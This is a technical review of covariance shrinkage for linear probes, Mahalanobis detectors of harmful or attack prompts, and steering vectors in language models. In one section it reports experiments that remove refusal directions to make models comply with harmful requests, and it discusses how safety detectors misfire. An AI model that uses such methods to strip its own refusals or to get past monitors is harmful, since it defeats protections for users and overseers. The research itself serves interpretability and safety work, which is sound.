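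LDA weights each coordinate by its mean difference divided by its variance. The correct weights are 2/1 = 2 and 0.2/4 = 0.05, but the prompts' covariance gives 2/1 = 2 and 0.2/0.01 = 20, so the probe mostly detects prompt length. The table assumes Gaussian activations and a threshold halfway between the class means. It uses the exact covariance of each population, so none of the errors come from sampling.

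| Covariance used | Length weight relative to concept weight | Accuracy on similar prompts | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (δ alone) | 0.1 | 84% | 84% |
| prompts, ρ = 0 | 10 | 92% | 54% |
| prompts, ρ = 0.02 (best for 200 prompts) | 5.0 | 91% | 56% |
| prompts, ρ = 0.5 | 0.29 | 85% | 81% |
| text on which the probe is used | 0.025 | 84% | 84% |

Heavy shrinkage would have prevented most of the damage, but the prompts give no evidence that it is needed. The formula gives 0.02 because 200 prompts are plenty for estimating two variances. With more prompts of the same kind, ρ approaches zero and the accuracy in use drops toward 54%. Cross-validation doesn't help either, since it selects ρ = 0 because length also separates the classes in held-out prompts from the same set.

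The mean difference of 0.2 could be an accident of wording, for instance if the prompts with the concept are one word longer on average. Such small differences are hard to avoid when people write prompts by hand, and the inverse covariance magnifies them because everything else is held constant.

### Estimating on some sentences and measuring on others

One way to look for such effects is to estimate the covariance on one set of texts and apply it to another. Godoy Ortiz (2026) did this in *Meaning Contracts*, a study of how four language models with roughly 3 to 5 billion parameters represent meaning. The main data set has 1,200 sentences that express 40 properties, such as "hot", from ten subject domains in five languages. The study measures Mahalanobis distances between sentences, using a covariance estimated from the same 1,200 sentences. It doesn't shrink this matrix. When it averages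 activations over a sentence, it keeps only the matrix's top 128 eigenvectors, which removes directions with little variance.

The study reports that, by these distances, exact translations of a sentence are closest to each other. Freely reworded sentences about the same property are the farthest apart, even farther than sentences about different properties. Whitening can produce this order because properties differ mainly along high-variance directions and wordings along low-variance ones. The result for reworded sentences therefore depends on which directions count as high-variance, and so on which sentences were used to estimate the covariance.

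Godoy Ortiz repeated the measurement with other covariances, at the middle layer of each model.

| Sentences used for the covariance | Translations closest | Rewordings farthest, without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| half of the properties, from all ten domains | 4 of 4 models | 3 of 4 models |
| five domains, with distances measured in the other five | 4 of 4 models | 0 of 4 models |

Both findings largely held with disjoint sentences, but only the first held with disjoint domains. Both covariances come from 600 sentences, so the change in subject matter is a more plausible cause of the difference than the smaller sample alone. A covariance from five domains may have too little variance along the directions that separate properties in the other five. Whitening would then push those properties so far apart that they overlap with the rewordings.

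The second finding, however, did not reverse. The average distances of the three groups stayed in the same order in all four models, and only the strict separation between individual categories failed. Translations were closest in all 92 configurations that Godoy Ortiz ran with averaged activations, and the strict order held in 41 of them. Where it failed, the overlap averaged 5% of the distance between the closest and farthest groups. Even with the original covariance, the margin was only 6 to 17% of that distance, so a modest change in the matrix was enough to remove that margin.

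A covariance estimated from a differently constructed set of 3,840 sentences also kept translations closest in all four models, with both averaged and last-token activations. The sentences come from four families of templates, and Godoy Ortiz used them mainly to study whether activations cluster more tightly as a phrase becomes more specific. Translations stayed closest in all four models when any one family was removed, so no single template produced this result.

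A change in sample size can easily look like an effect of the prompts. In a related check, removing 8% of the sentences for awkward or suggestive wording lowered the share of layers that showed the clustering from 98% to 66%. But the deletions also made the groups unequal in size, and a measure of spread depends on the number of sentences. With 12 sentences in every group, the share returned to 97%.

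### Comparing the remedies

When tokens are dependent, the choice depends mainly on which covariance we want. We split Σ into B, the covariance of the part that all tokens in a prompt share, and Σ − B, the covariance of the part that varies within a prompt. The table uses 100 prompts of 50 tokens each, with r = 0.5.

| Vectors used | Equivalent independent vectors | Matrix estimated |
|---|---|---|
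| all tokens | 377 | Σ, averaged over positions |
| one token per prompt | 100 | Σ at that position |
| average over each prompt | 100 | B + (Σ − B)/k |
| tokens minus their prompt's average | at most 4,900 | Σ − B, up to scale |

Taking one token per prompt best matches a probe that reads a fixed position, and it makes the ordinary formulas valid if the prompts are independent. Averaging over each prompt's tokens suits a probe that also averages, because it mostly keeps the variation between prompts, which is the variation in such a probe's inputs.

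Cagnetta and Acevedo found that subtracting each text's average (the last row) eliminates the plateau, so the remaining vectors are much closer to independent. In practice, the subtraction also removes most of the variance along topic and language directions, and inverting the result magnifies exactly those directions. Hand-picked prompts create the same gap. If r were 0.5 in every direction, Σ − B would be half of Σ and only the scale would be lost.

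Correcting for hand-picked prompts requires other text, or at least outside information about it. Sampling across many templates is the most direct remedy, and it requires no extra model runs. With 200 prompts in total, using more templates with fewer prompts each gives a better estimate of Σ, provided that the templates resemble the text the probe will be used on.

Reweighting helps when the prompts include every type of real input, but in the wrong proportions. It can't make up for a type that is missing from the prompts. Suppose 20 of 200 prompts are in Spanish, but half of the real inputs will be. We can give the Spanish prompts half of the total weight. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a prompt's weight and both sums run over the prompts. Here it falls from 200 to 72, so the shrinkage intensity should rise.

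A target from broader text can supply variation that the prompts lack, but the usual formula will then choose the wrong ρ. In the example with prompt length, suppose the target has the correct variances, 1 and 4. The target and the prompts differ greatly along the length direction, and the formula treats that difference as error in the target. For 200 prompts it gives ρ = 0.0006, and the accuracy in use stays near 54%, compared with 84% at ρ = 0.5. So when the target is meant to correct a selection problem, ρ has to be chosen another way, such as with a small held-out sample of real inputs. Without such a sample, it can be safer to use the covariance of the broader text alone and take only δ from the hand-picked prompts.

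## Using the estimate in a probe or detector

A probe uses the covariance to choose a single direction, W⁻¹δ, while a Mahalanobis detector uses the inverse in every direction. Someone building a probe can avoid the covariance by using δ alone or by fitting a logistic regression. Shrinkage is therefore worth using in a probe only if the resulting probe outperforms both.

### A two-dimensional comparison

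Suppose the within-class covariance W is diagonal with variances 9 and 1, and the class means differ by δ = (3, 1). The means are then one standard deviation apart in each coordinate, so both coordinates are equally informative.

Studies of probes usually report the AUROC. If we randomly draw one example that has the concept and one that lacks it, the AUROC is the chance that the first gets the higher score. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1. Along a direction w, the class means are s = wᵀδ/√(wᵀWw) standard deviations apart. The difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of one score, so for Gaussian classes the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

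| Direction | Weights on the two coordinates | Separation s | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference δ | 3 : 1 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| LDA with W shrunk halfway toward 5I | 9 : 7 | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| LDA with the exact W | 1 : 3 | 1.41 | 0.84 |

The mean difference gives most weight to the noisier coordinate, which contributes 81 of the 82 units of variance in the score. Its AUROC is barely higher than that of the noisier coordinate alone (0.76). Shrinking halfway turns the variances into 7 and 3 and recovers less than half of the lost AUROC. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why nothing can beat the last row: for Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the LDA score increases with the likelihood ratio, and no other score has a higher AUROC. Shrinking W when we know it can therefore only lower the AUROC, but shrinkage can help when we have to estimate W.

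### Two rivals that need no covariance

Marks and Tegmark introduced the mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent the truth of a statement. The probe scores activations along δ. They first reported that it generalised better than other probes. In the abstract reproduced by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, they claim only that it generalises equally well, though they add that it finds directions with more causal influence on the model's output. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) still tests it alongside logistic regression.

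The variant of the mass-mean probe (MMP) that uses an inverse covariance is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). *How well do truth probes generalise?* lists it as "MMP-IID", with IID for "independent and identically distributed", because the covariance correction is right only for activations that vary in the same way as the training data.

Logistic regression fits w by minimising the average of log(1 + e^(−y·wᵀx)) over the training examples, where y is 1 or −1. With few examples it needs an L2 penalty, τ‖w‖², to keep the weights small. It never computes a covariance, but it gives the LDA direction when the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the data are unlimited and there is no penalty.

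The penalty also does much the same job as shrinkage. For small scores u, log(1 + e^(−u)) is about log 2 − u/2 + u²/8. If the classes are equally common and we centre the activations, putting this into the loss and setting the derivative to zero gives

w ≈ (V + 8τI)⁻¹δ,

where V is the total covariance. This is LDA with a ridge of 8τ. A strong penalty pushes the direction toward δ, as heavy shrinkage does. In scikit-learn, where the setting C is the inverse of the penalty strength, the ridge is 4/(nC). So a comparison between logistic regression and shrinkage LDA is partly a comparison between two ways of choosing the ridge.

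### Thousands of examples

Lee and colleagues compared these probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of correct and hallucinated answers. The scores are averages over the nine model-dataset pairs, using the best layer for each pair.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| Mean difference plus four further directions | 0.891 |
| LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 |
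| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Full whitening, then logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.790 |

Using the covariance clearly helps, since LDA scores 0.086 higher than the mean difference. Penalised logistic regression scores higher still, for reasons that aren't obvious. A small neural network scored within 0.002 of logistic regression in every combination, so a curved boundary would not have helped. LDA and logistic regression are both linear and differ only in the direction they use.

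Lee and colleagues suggest that the data are not Gaussian. Normality tests rejected a normal distribution for both classes in all nine combinations. The skewness was at most 0.55 in size and the excess kurtosis ranged from −1.1 to 0.2. With thousands of examples such tests reject even tiny departures, but −1.1 is not tiny. An equal mixture of two normal distributions 3.4 standard deviations apart has that kurtosis, so a class may contain distinct subgroups. The tails are mostly lighter than normal, which makes heavy tails an unlikely explanation for the gap. (Single coordinates can still have heavy tails when the combined score does not.)

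Another possible explanation is that LDA used too little shrinkage. Lee and colleagues set C to 0.001, the best value in their tests, on standardised activations. Five-fold cross-validation leaves between 3,308 and 16,000 training examples, so the ridge approximation gives shrinkage intensities from about 0.55 with the fewest examples to 0.2 with the most. These are probably underestimates, because the loss curves less when predictions are confident. For a participation ratio of 200, the squared-error formula would give only 0.06 with 3,308 examples, and less with a larger training set. A labelled search over ρ for the LDA probe would show how much of the remaining 0.032 comes from too little shrinkage.

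With 200 examples or fewer, PLS-DA restricted to three components beat logistic regression fitted to all dimensions. By 500 examples, logistic regression was ahead. PLS-DA picks directions one at a time by their covariance with the label, starting with δ. Directions with little variance have little covariance with anything, so PLS-DA mostly avoids them, much as heavy shrinkage does.

These probes may not work on a model's own answers. In the main datasets, the model only reads supplied answers. In a pilot with 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote, the mean difference computed from the supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477, which is about chance. It was almost perpendicular to the mean difference computed from the model's own answers, and a better covariance estimate would not fix that.

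### Hundreds of thousands of examples

A linear probe can have weaknesses that remain even with enough data to make covariance error negligible. Bhandari and colleagues had 643,000 training examples for Gemma-2-2b and 1.22 million each for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and their Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage intensities were between 0.00002 and 0.00008. A neural network with three hidden layers still outperformed the linear probe. The table gives AUROC on the validation set they used to choose layers.

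| Model | Mean difference | Logistic regression | LDA | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.657 | 0.728 | 0.767 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.656 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.541 | 0.652 | 0.696 | 0.792 |

On separate test questions, the network scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher than LDA. Going from 20,000 examples to the full set raised LDA's test score by 0.054 on Llama and 0.033 on Qwen. Choosing ρ by validation score then gave values of 0.01 to 0.3 for Llama, more than a hundred times the formula's values, but this raised the test scores by at most 0.010. At ρ = 1, which here leaves only the variances, the validation scores of all three models fell to between 0.52 and 0.65. The correlations therefore matter a lot, and the large sample was already enough to estimate them well.

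The task is very different from that of Lee and colleagues, which may be why their neural network gained nothing. Bhandari and colleagues append the word "True" or "False" to each answer, and the probe must classify whether that word fits. Correct and wrong answers occur equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the word is informative alone. A linear probe succeeds only if the model has already combined the two. A neural network could combine them itself, using one direction for correctness and another for the appended word, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. Their result shows that covariance error doesn't explain every advantage of a nonlinear probe, but the size of the advantage may be specific to this design.

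LDA also beat logistic regression here, the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found. Bhandari and colleagues used C = 1, which applies almost no penalty with so many examples. A stronger penalty can improve logistic regression by an amount comparable to the difference between the two methods. When Lee and colleagues lowered C from 1 to 0.001 on instruction-tuned models, the AUROC of logistic regression rose from 0.935 to 0.957, a gain of about two thirds of its lead over LDA in their main experiment.

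The probe with the best validation score does not always transfer best. When Bhandari and colleagues tested the Qwen probes on questions about obscure subjects, the plain mean difference scored 0.672, ahead of LDA (0.595) and the neural network (0.573). On Gemma, the mean difference was indistinguishable from chance on the same questions.

### Why whitening helps some probes and hurts others

Lee and colleagues' score dropped from 0.952 to 0.790 after whitening, although whitening loses no information when the covariance is invertible. The logistic regression kept its penalty, but the penalty no longer supplied shrinkage. After full whitening, the total covariance is the identity, so the ridge penalty only rescales the solution. In the original coordinates, the direction is V⁻¹δ however strong the penalty is.

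At the other extreme, Holstege and colleagues prove that as the penalty goes to zero, logistic regression on whitened data approaches the pseudo-inverse direction V⁺δ, which collapses the training scores to two values. The proof assumes balanced classes and at least as many dimensions as examples.

For Gaussian classes, if we know δ but use S in place of the true covariance, the separation s is multiplied by about √(1 − d/n), whatever the true covariance is. With d = 4,096, the factor is 0.86 for the training folds of Lee and colleagues' largest dataset, and a probe that could reach an AUROC of 0.952 would reach 0.92. On their middle dataset, with 4,678 training examples, the factor is 0.35 and the AUROC is 0.72. On the smallest, n is below d, so the covariance of the training fold has no inverse. An average of 0.790 is about what we would expect.

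The signal in these datasets also lay mostly in high-variance directions. Logistic regression on just the top 100 principal components scored 0.929, so whitening amplified thousands of other directions for little benefit. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) analyses the same problem in anomaly detectors and finds that shrinkage can correct it only to a limited extent when the signal is concentrated this way.

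Holstege and colleagues, however, found that whitening made probes more robust. One of their tasks is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where most waterbirds appear over water. A probe can score well by recognising the background, but it then fails on waterbirds photographed on land. The training set has only 56 such photographs. Compared with no preprocessing, whitening raised accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on a task about hair colour in photographs of faces, but not on a language task where negation words were the misleading cue.

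Their explanation is based on the penalty, which on unwhitened data is τ Σ vⱼ²/sⱼ, where vⱼ is the weight on the j-th whitened coordinate and sⱼ is the variance along the corresponding eigenvector. The penalty for a given vⱼ is larger when the variance is low, so the probe relies more on high-variance directions, which in these photographs apparently include the background. Whitening makes the penalty for a given weight the same in every direction.

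The example with variances 9 and 1 shows when this is an advantage. Suppose that one of the two gaps between the class means arose by chance in the training data and is absent when the detector is used. The table gives the AUROC for the same three directions as before.

| Direction | Both gaps remain | High-variance gap vanishes | Low-variance gap vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
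| Half shrinkage | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Exact LDA | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Whitening corresponds to the last row. It protects against a misleading cue with high variance, such as the background of a photograph, but increases the harm from one with low variance, as in the earlier example with prompts of nearly equal length. Lee and colleagues measured performance on more data of the same kind, where there is no misleading cue to protect against, leaving only the estimation error.

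Holstege and colleagues normally whiten with nonlinear shrinkage, but using the sample covariance instead made no significant difference on any of their three tasks. Two of the tasks had far more examples than dimensions, so there was little to correct. The bird task had 4,795 training images and 2,048 network features, and shrinkage did better on average, but not reliably. In their simulations, whitening with the sample covariance failed badly when there were about as many dimensions as examples, and shrinkage prevented this. So their benchmarks don't show that shrinkage is unnecessary with a few hundred prompts.

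### A detector for harmful prompts

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) built a detector that computes an LDA direction at every layer. For each prompt, it records how strongly the last token's activation points along each layer's direction. A very small neural network then classifies seven features of that sequence, such as how steadily it rises from layer to layer. They report the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, F1 combines the share caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The table combines two of their comparisons. The last column is for 100 training examples, probably with Llama-8B, since the Ledoit–Wolf figure matches that model's result elsewhere in the paper.

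| Direction at each layer | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, no regularisation | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 | |
| LDA, variances only | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Mean difference | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 | |
| LDA, fixed ridge of 0.01 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| LDA, Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |

Regularising makes a difference of about 25 points, but the choice of regulariser matters very little. Ledoit–Wolf leads the fixed ridge by 0.3 to 0.4 points with the full training set, which is below the paper's 0.5-point threshold for significance. It leads the plain mean difference by only 0.5 to 0.8 points.

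The paper's text reports that Ledoit–Wolf has a particular advantage with 100 examples and that the fixed ridge underperforms, but its table shows the ridge ahead by 2.1 points. Either the text or a number in the table must be wrong, so the paper cannot support a preference for Ledoit–Wolf with small samples. It would not be surprising if the ridge did better, since the Ledoit–Wolf formula doesn't optimise classification.

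Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the result in the first row to covariances that cannot be inverted, but their full training set has more than 10,000 examples and these models have d = 4,096, so S should have an inverse. By the √(1 − d/n) rule, LDA would keep at least three quarters of its separation and should easily beat random directions. Omitting shrinkage should not cause a drop this large when n is well above d. The comparison may have used a smaller sample, or low numerical precision may have spoiled the inversion.

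Random directions reach an F1 score of 77 because the small network can learn from the information in the 32 or so projections. F1 is therefore only a rough measure of how good each direction is. In a separate comparison using only the final layer, LDA beat logistic regression on all four models tested, by 0.2 to 1.9 points.

### Mahalanobis detectors

A detector for unfamiliar inputs has no δ, because nobody knows in advance how the inputs will differ. It has to measure distance in every direction, including those in which the reference sample did not vary. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses such a detector to find new kinds of attack on a language model. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt to the mean of known safe prompts and to the mean of known unsafe ones, using the same covariance for both. It flags the prompt if both distances are above a threshold.

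In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested what happens when the reference sample is small. An intent is something a user wants a chatbot to do, such as set an alarm, and the task is to detect requests that fit none of the intents the chatbot knows. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with d = 768, on five or ten examples per intent and estimated the covariance from the same examples. The table gives the AUROC for four treatments of that covariance.

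| Dataset | Vectors | Pseudo-inverse | Variances only | Shrinkage, ρ = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| CLINC150, 5 per intent | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150, 10 per intent | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.960 |

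The pseudo-inverse does badly on small samples because it ignores every direction that the sample did not cover, and an unfamiliar request is likely to differ in those directions. Any method that gives them a positive variance recovers most of the lost performance. The shrinkage intensity hardly matters, since a fixed value of 0.1 does as well as the formula. Dropping all the correlations barely reduces performance. With 1,500 vectors, about two per dimension, these methods no longer outperform the pseudo-inverse.

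More data helps more than shrinkage, however. For the detector with 60 vectors, Talur and colleagues also estimated the covariance from all 30,000 or so training requests, without changing the fine-tuned model. The AUROC rose to 0.989, so shrinkage had recovered only about two thirds of what was lost by using the small sample. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 vectors. Sample size may not explain all of it, because nearly all of the 30,000 requests were new to the model. Fine-tuning tends to pull a model's own training examples into tight clusters, so their covariance may understate how much new requests vary.

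A detector can also have a high AUROC and a badly placed threshold, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose Σ is the identity with d = 4,096, and we estimate it from 200 prompts with ρ = 0.1. The shrunk matrix has a variance of about 18.6 in the directions that the prompts cover and 0.1 in the other 3,897. With this matrix, the average squared distance from the mean is about 220 for the 200 prompts and about 39,000 for new prompts from the same distribution. Nearly all of the larger distance comes from the uncovered directions, so a threshold based on the original prompts would flag every new one.

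The effect is smaller but still present when n exceeds d. Without shrinkage, the average squared distance of new Gaussian inputs is about 1/(1 − d/n) times that of the sample, or twice as large at n = 2d and 11% larger at n = 10d. The threshold therefore has to come from ordinary inputs not used to estimate the covariance.

Reducing the dimension before estimating the covariance lowers d/n. *TrajGuard* (2026), which monitors for attacks while the model generates its answer, projects activations onto their leading principal components and fits separate means and shrunk covariances for harmless and malicious text. This makes the distances more stable, but the detector can't detect anything unusual in the discarded directions.

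The reference sample must also exclude the inputs the detector is meant to catch. In one test in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a detector with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage treated one class as unfamiliar although the reference data included examples of it. The AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing. Removing that class from the reference data raised the AUROC to 0.911. The detector used only 77 features, so the low score had little to do with a shortage of data, and no choice of ρ would have corrected it.

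## Using the estimate to steer or to erase a concept

The best direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one for changing it. A probe can use any coordinate that helps it detect the concept, but steering changes the activations, and later layers respond to everything we add.

In the two-dimensional example, the concept shifts activations by δ = (2, 0), but the best probe direction is (5, −4), because subtracting the second coordinate removes noise from the first. Steering along (5, −4) would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept leaves unchanged.

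### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues (2014) distinguished filters from activation patterns in brain recordings, and Sadeghi and Becker apply the distinction to language models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. A probe that computes the score wᵀh from an activation h uses w as a filter. The matching activation pattern is Vw, where V is the total covariance. Each entry of Vw is the covariance between one coordinate of h and the score, so Vw shows how activations change on average as the score rises.

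For the discriminant, w = W⁻¹δ. Substituting V = W + pq δδᵀ gives

VW⁻¹δ = δ + pq δ(δᵀW⁻¹δ) = (1 + pqD²)δ,

where D² is again the squared Mahalanobis distance between the class means. The pattern of the discriminant is therefore δ itself, up to length. In the example, V has variances of 6 and 5 and a covariance of 4, and multiplying it by (5, −4) gives (14, 0).

This doesn't prove that δ is the better steering vector. Suppose the later layers detect the concept with the filter w, so that adding v to an activation changes their score by wᵀv. For a fixed ordinary length, the change is largest when v points along w, but for a fixed Mahalanobis length, √(vᵀW⁻¹v), it is largest when v points along Ww, which is δ. Which vector is better therefore depends on whether the side effects of a push grow with its ordinary length or with its Mahalanobis length, which measures how unusual the push is compared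 with normal variation. In the example, a push of ordinary length 2 changes the score by 12.8 along w and by 10 along δ. Per unit of Mahalanobis length, the change is 6.4 along w and 6.7 along δ.

### Probing and steering at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested the family of directions (W + λI)⁻¹δ, which runs from the discriminant at small λ to the mean difference at large λ. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. They estimated δ and W from 2,944 true and false answers to 408 questions for truthfulness, and from 1,000 positive and negative reviews for sentiment. Both samples are smaller than the hidden dimension, and answers to the same question are not independent.

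They set λ as a multiple of t, the average within-class variance, from 0.001t to 1,000t. The shrinkage intensity, ρ = λ/(λ + t), therefore ranges from 0.001 to 0.999. The value of t is about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma.

To steer, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations from the last prompt token onward. The truthfulness effect is the rise in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. The sentiment effect is the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after "Overall, the experience was". A larger multiple has a larger effect but also disturbs the model more. They therefore compared the directions' effects using, for each direction, the multiple that changed next-token predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

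The ranges in the table include every tested λ whose result was within one standard error of the best.

| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Best λ/t for probing | Best λ/t for steering | Steering effect at λ = t, relative to δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | 1 to 3 | 316 | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 1 | 100 to 316 | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3 to 1 | 32 | 0.64 |
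| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 3 | 32 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3 | 32 | 0.79 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 1 | 10 to 32 | 1.00 |

Probing worked best near λ = t (ρ = 0.5), and steering worked best at 10 to 316 times that λ (ρ between 0.91 and 0.997). In Gemma, δ was a very poor probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but it still steered the model.

Even the probing optimum is higher than the squared-error formula would usually give. With 1,000 independent reviews and d = 4,096, the formula gives ρ = 0.5 only if the participation ratio is about 800, far above the values Quemy measured.

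A simple model explains most of the steering results. It assumes that only the part of the push along δ affects the behaviour, so the effect is the cosine between the direction and δ times the strength that the side-effect limit allows. At the probe end of the family, the cosine is 0.25 to 0.46 and the limit allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along δ, so the predicted effect is smaller than for δ itself. Moving slightly away from δ can still increase the effect, because it reduces the side effect more than the cosine. Along the family, the predicted effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured ones. The predictions were too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where other components of the push evidently helped, and for both concepts in Gemma.

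The optimal shrinkage was also higher for steering than for probing at other depths, and this held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama where δ did not steer truthfulness at all. Rotating activations toward the direction, instead of adding the direction to them, also worked best with more shrinkage than probing in the four cases where the rotation was strong enough to reach the side-effect limit.

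### Matched texts and predictions that failed

The probe and steering texts differed in these experiments. The steering prompts for truthfulness began with an instruction that the probe texts lacked. For sentiment, the probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the tests with matching texts.

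Steering still worked best with more shrinkage than probing did in all six combinations, but the best values of λ changed. For sentiment in Llama, the best λ rose from 3t to 32t for probing, and from 32t to between 100t and 316t for steering. The sentiment direction at λ = t now had 22 to 54% of the effect of δ, compared with 76 to 100% before.

They had also predicted that some intermediate direction would beat δ by at least 10% on new data. With the original texts, the prediction failed for truthfulness in all three models, though Qwen came close at 9.6%. It held for sentiment in all three, with gains of 27 to 56%. With matched texts, the sentiment gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The truthfulness gain in Gemma rose to 87%, but mainly because δ steered much less without the instruction. So a researcher can expect steering to need more shrinkage than probing,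 but can't assume that some intermediate value will clearly beat δ.

Another test steered the models toward answering "I don't know" to factual questions. The probe direction was expected to raise the abstention rate less than δ would, but this was confirmed only in Llama. On questions where Llama's wrong answers were inconsistent, the probe direction raised abstention by 32 percentage points, while δ raised it by 44. The increases were 28 and 30 points in Qwen, and 18 for both directions in Gemma. Steering only on questions that the probe flagged was expected to keep at least 80% of this gain while losing no more than half as many correct answers, but it did so only in Qwen.

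Filters and patterns must also be transferred between models differently. If a matrix M maps one model's activations to another's, a push v becomes Mv. A probe scores activations, so it must be multiplied by the transpose of the matrix that maps the second model's activations back to the first's. Truthfulness probes transferred to Gemma this way kept 88 to 89% of their above-chance AUROC, while those transferred like pushes kept only 10%. Probes kept more of their performance than δ kept of its steering effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds fixed in advance.

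### A poor estimate or the wrong direction

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* compares steering with refusal directions obtained from δ and from LDA. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests the steered model complied with. Adding the direction changes the activation h to h + αu, where u is a unit vector in that direction, and removing it changes h to h − (uᵀh)u.

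| Model and intervention | δ | LDA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, adding | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, removing | 72 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-27B, adding | 92 | 68 |
| Gemma-2-27B, removing | 88 | 1 |

δ also performed better in all four comparisons when steering was applied only while the model processed the prompt. The paper attributes this to too few samples, but its experimental design does not rule out other explanations.

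We can learn little about the effect of sample size from the rows for removal, because LDA is at a disadvantage there however well we estimate W. Removing δ eliminates the mean difference, whereas removing u leaves √(1 − c²) of its length, where c is the cosine between u and δ. With cosines of 0.25 to 0.46, as at the probe end of Sadeghi and Becker's family, 89 to 97% of the length remains. Even with the exact covariance, removing (5, −4) in the two-dimensional example leaves 62% of it.

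The LDA runs also used almost no shrinkage, with a ridge of only 0.0001. The vectors added to Qwen had a length of 40. If activations typically deviate from their class mean by a similar length, the average variance across the d = 3,584 dimensions is about 0.45, which makes ρ about 0.0002. The paper's main refusal experiment used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. If the comparison used the same prompts, the "LDA" direction was essentially δ⊥, the part of δ outside the span of the within-class deviations. Finally, the comparison fixed the length of the added vector but not the size of its side effect, so the two directions may have disturbed the model by different amounts.

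One experiment could test whether the problem is too little data or an unsuitable direction. We would keep δ fixed, estimate W from 250, 2,500, 25,000 and 250,000 prompts in the same format, try the full range of ρ each time, and compare all directions at the same level of side effects. If the problem is too little data, the best ρ for steering should fall as n grows, and LDA should eventually steer better than δ. If a filter is the wrong vector to add, the best ρ for steering should stay near 1 even as the best ρ for probing falls.

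Sadeghi and Becker estimated W only once for each model and concept, so their results cannot settle this, but they favour the second explanation. The same estimate of W, at the same λ, gave an AUROC of about 0.96 on new truthfulness questions but only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of δ. Noise alone should not make an estimate that improves a probe this much steer this poorly, although steering could be more sensitive to errors in some directions.

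### Matching the covariance of another class

Adding δ also has a theoretical justification. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) shows that, of all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that give one class the mean of another, adding δ changes the first class's activations least in mean square. This requires no covariance estimate.

They then require the covariances to match too. If the original class has mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and the target class has μ₁ and Σ₁, the smallest change is

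h → μ₁ + A(h − μ₀), with A = Σ₀^(−½)(Σ₀^½ Σ₁ Σ₀^½)^½ Σ₀^(−½).

Along a shared eigenvector, A multiplies deviations from the mean by the ratio of the standard deviations. If the variance is 4 in the original class and 9 in the target class, the factor is 1.5.

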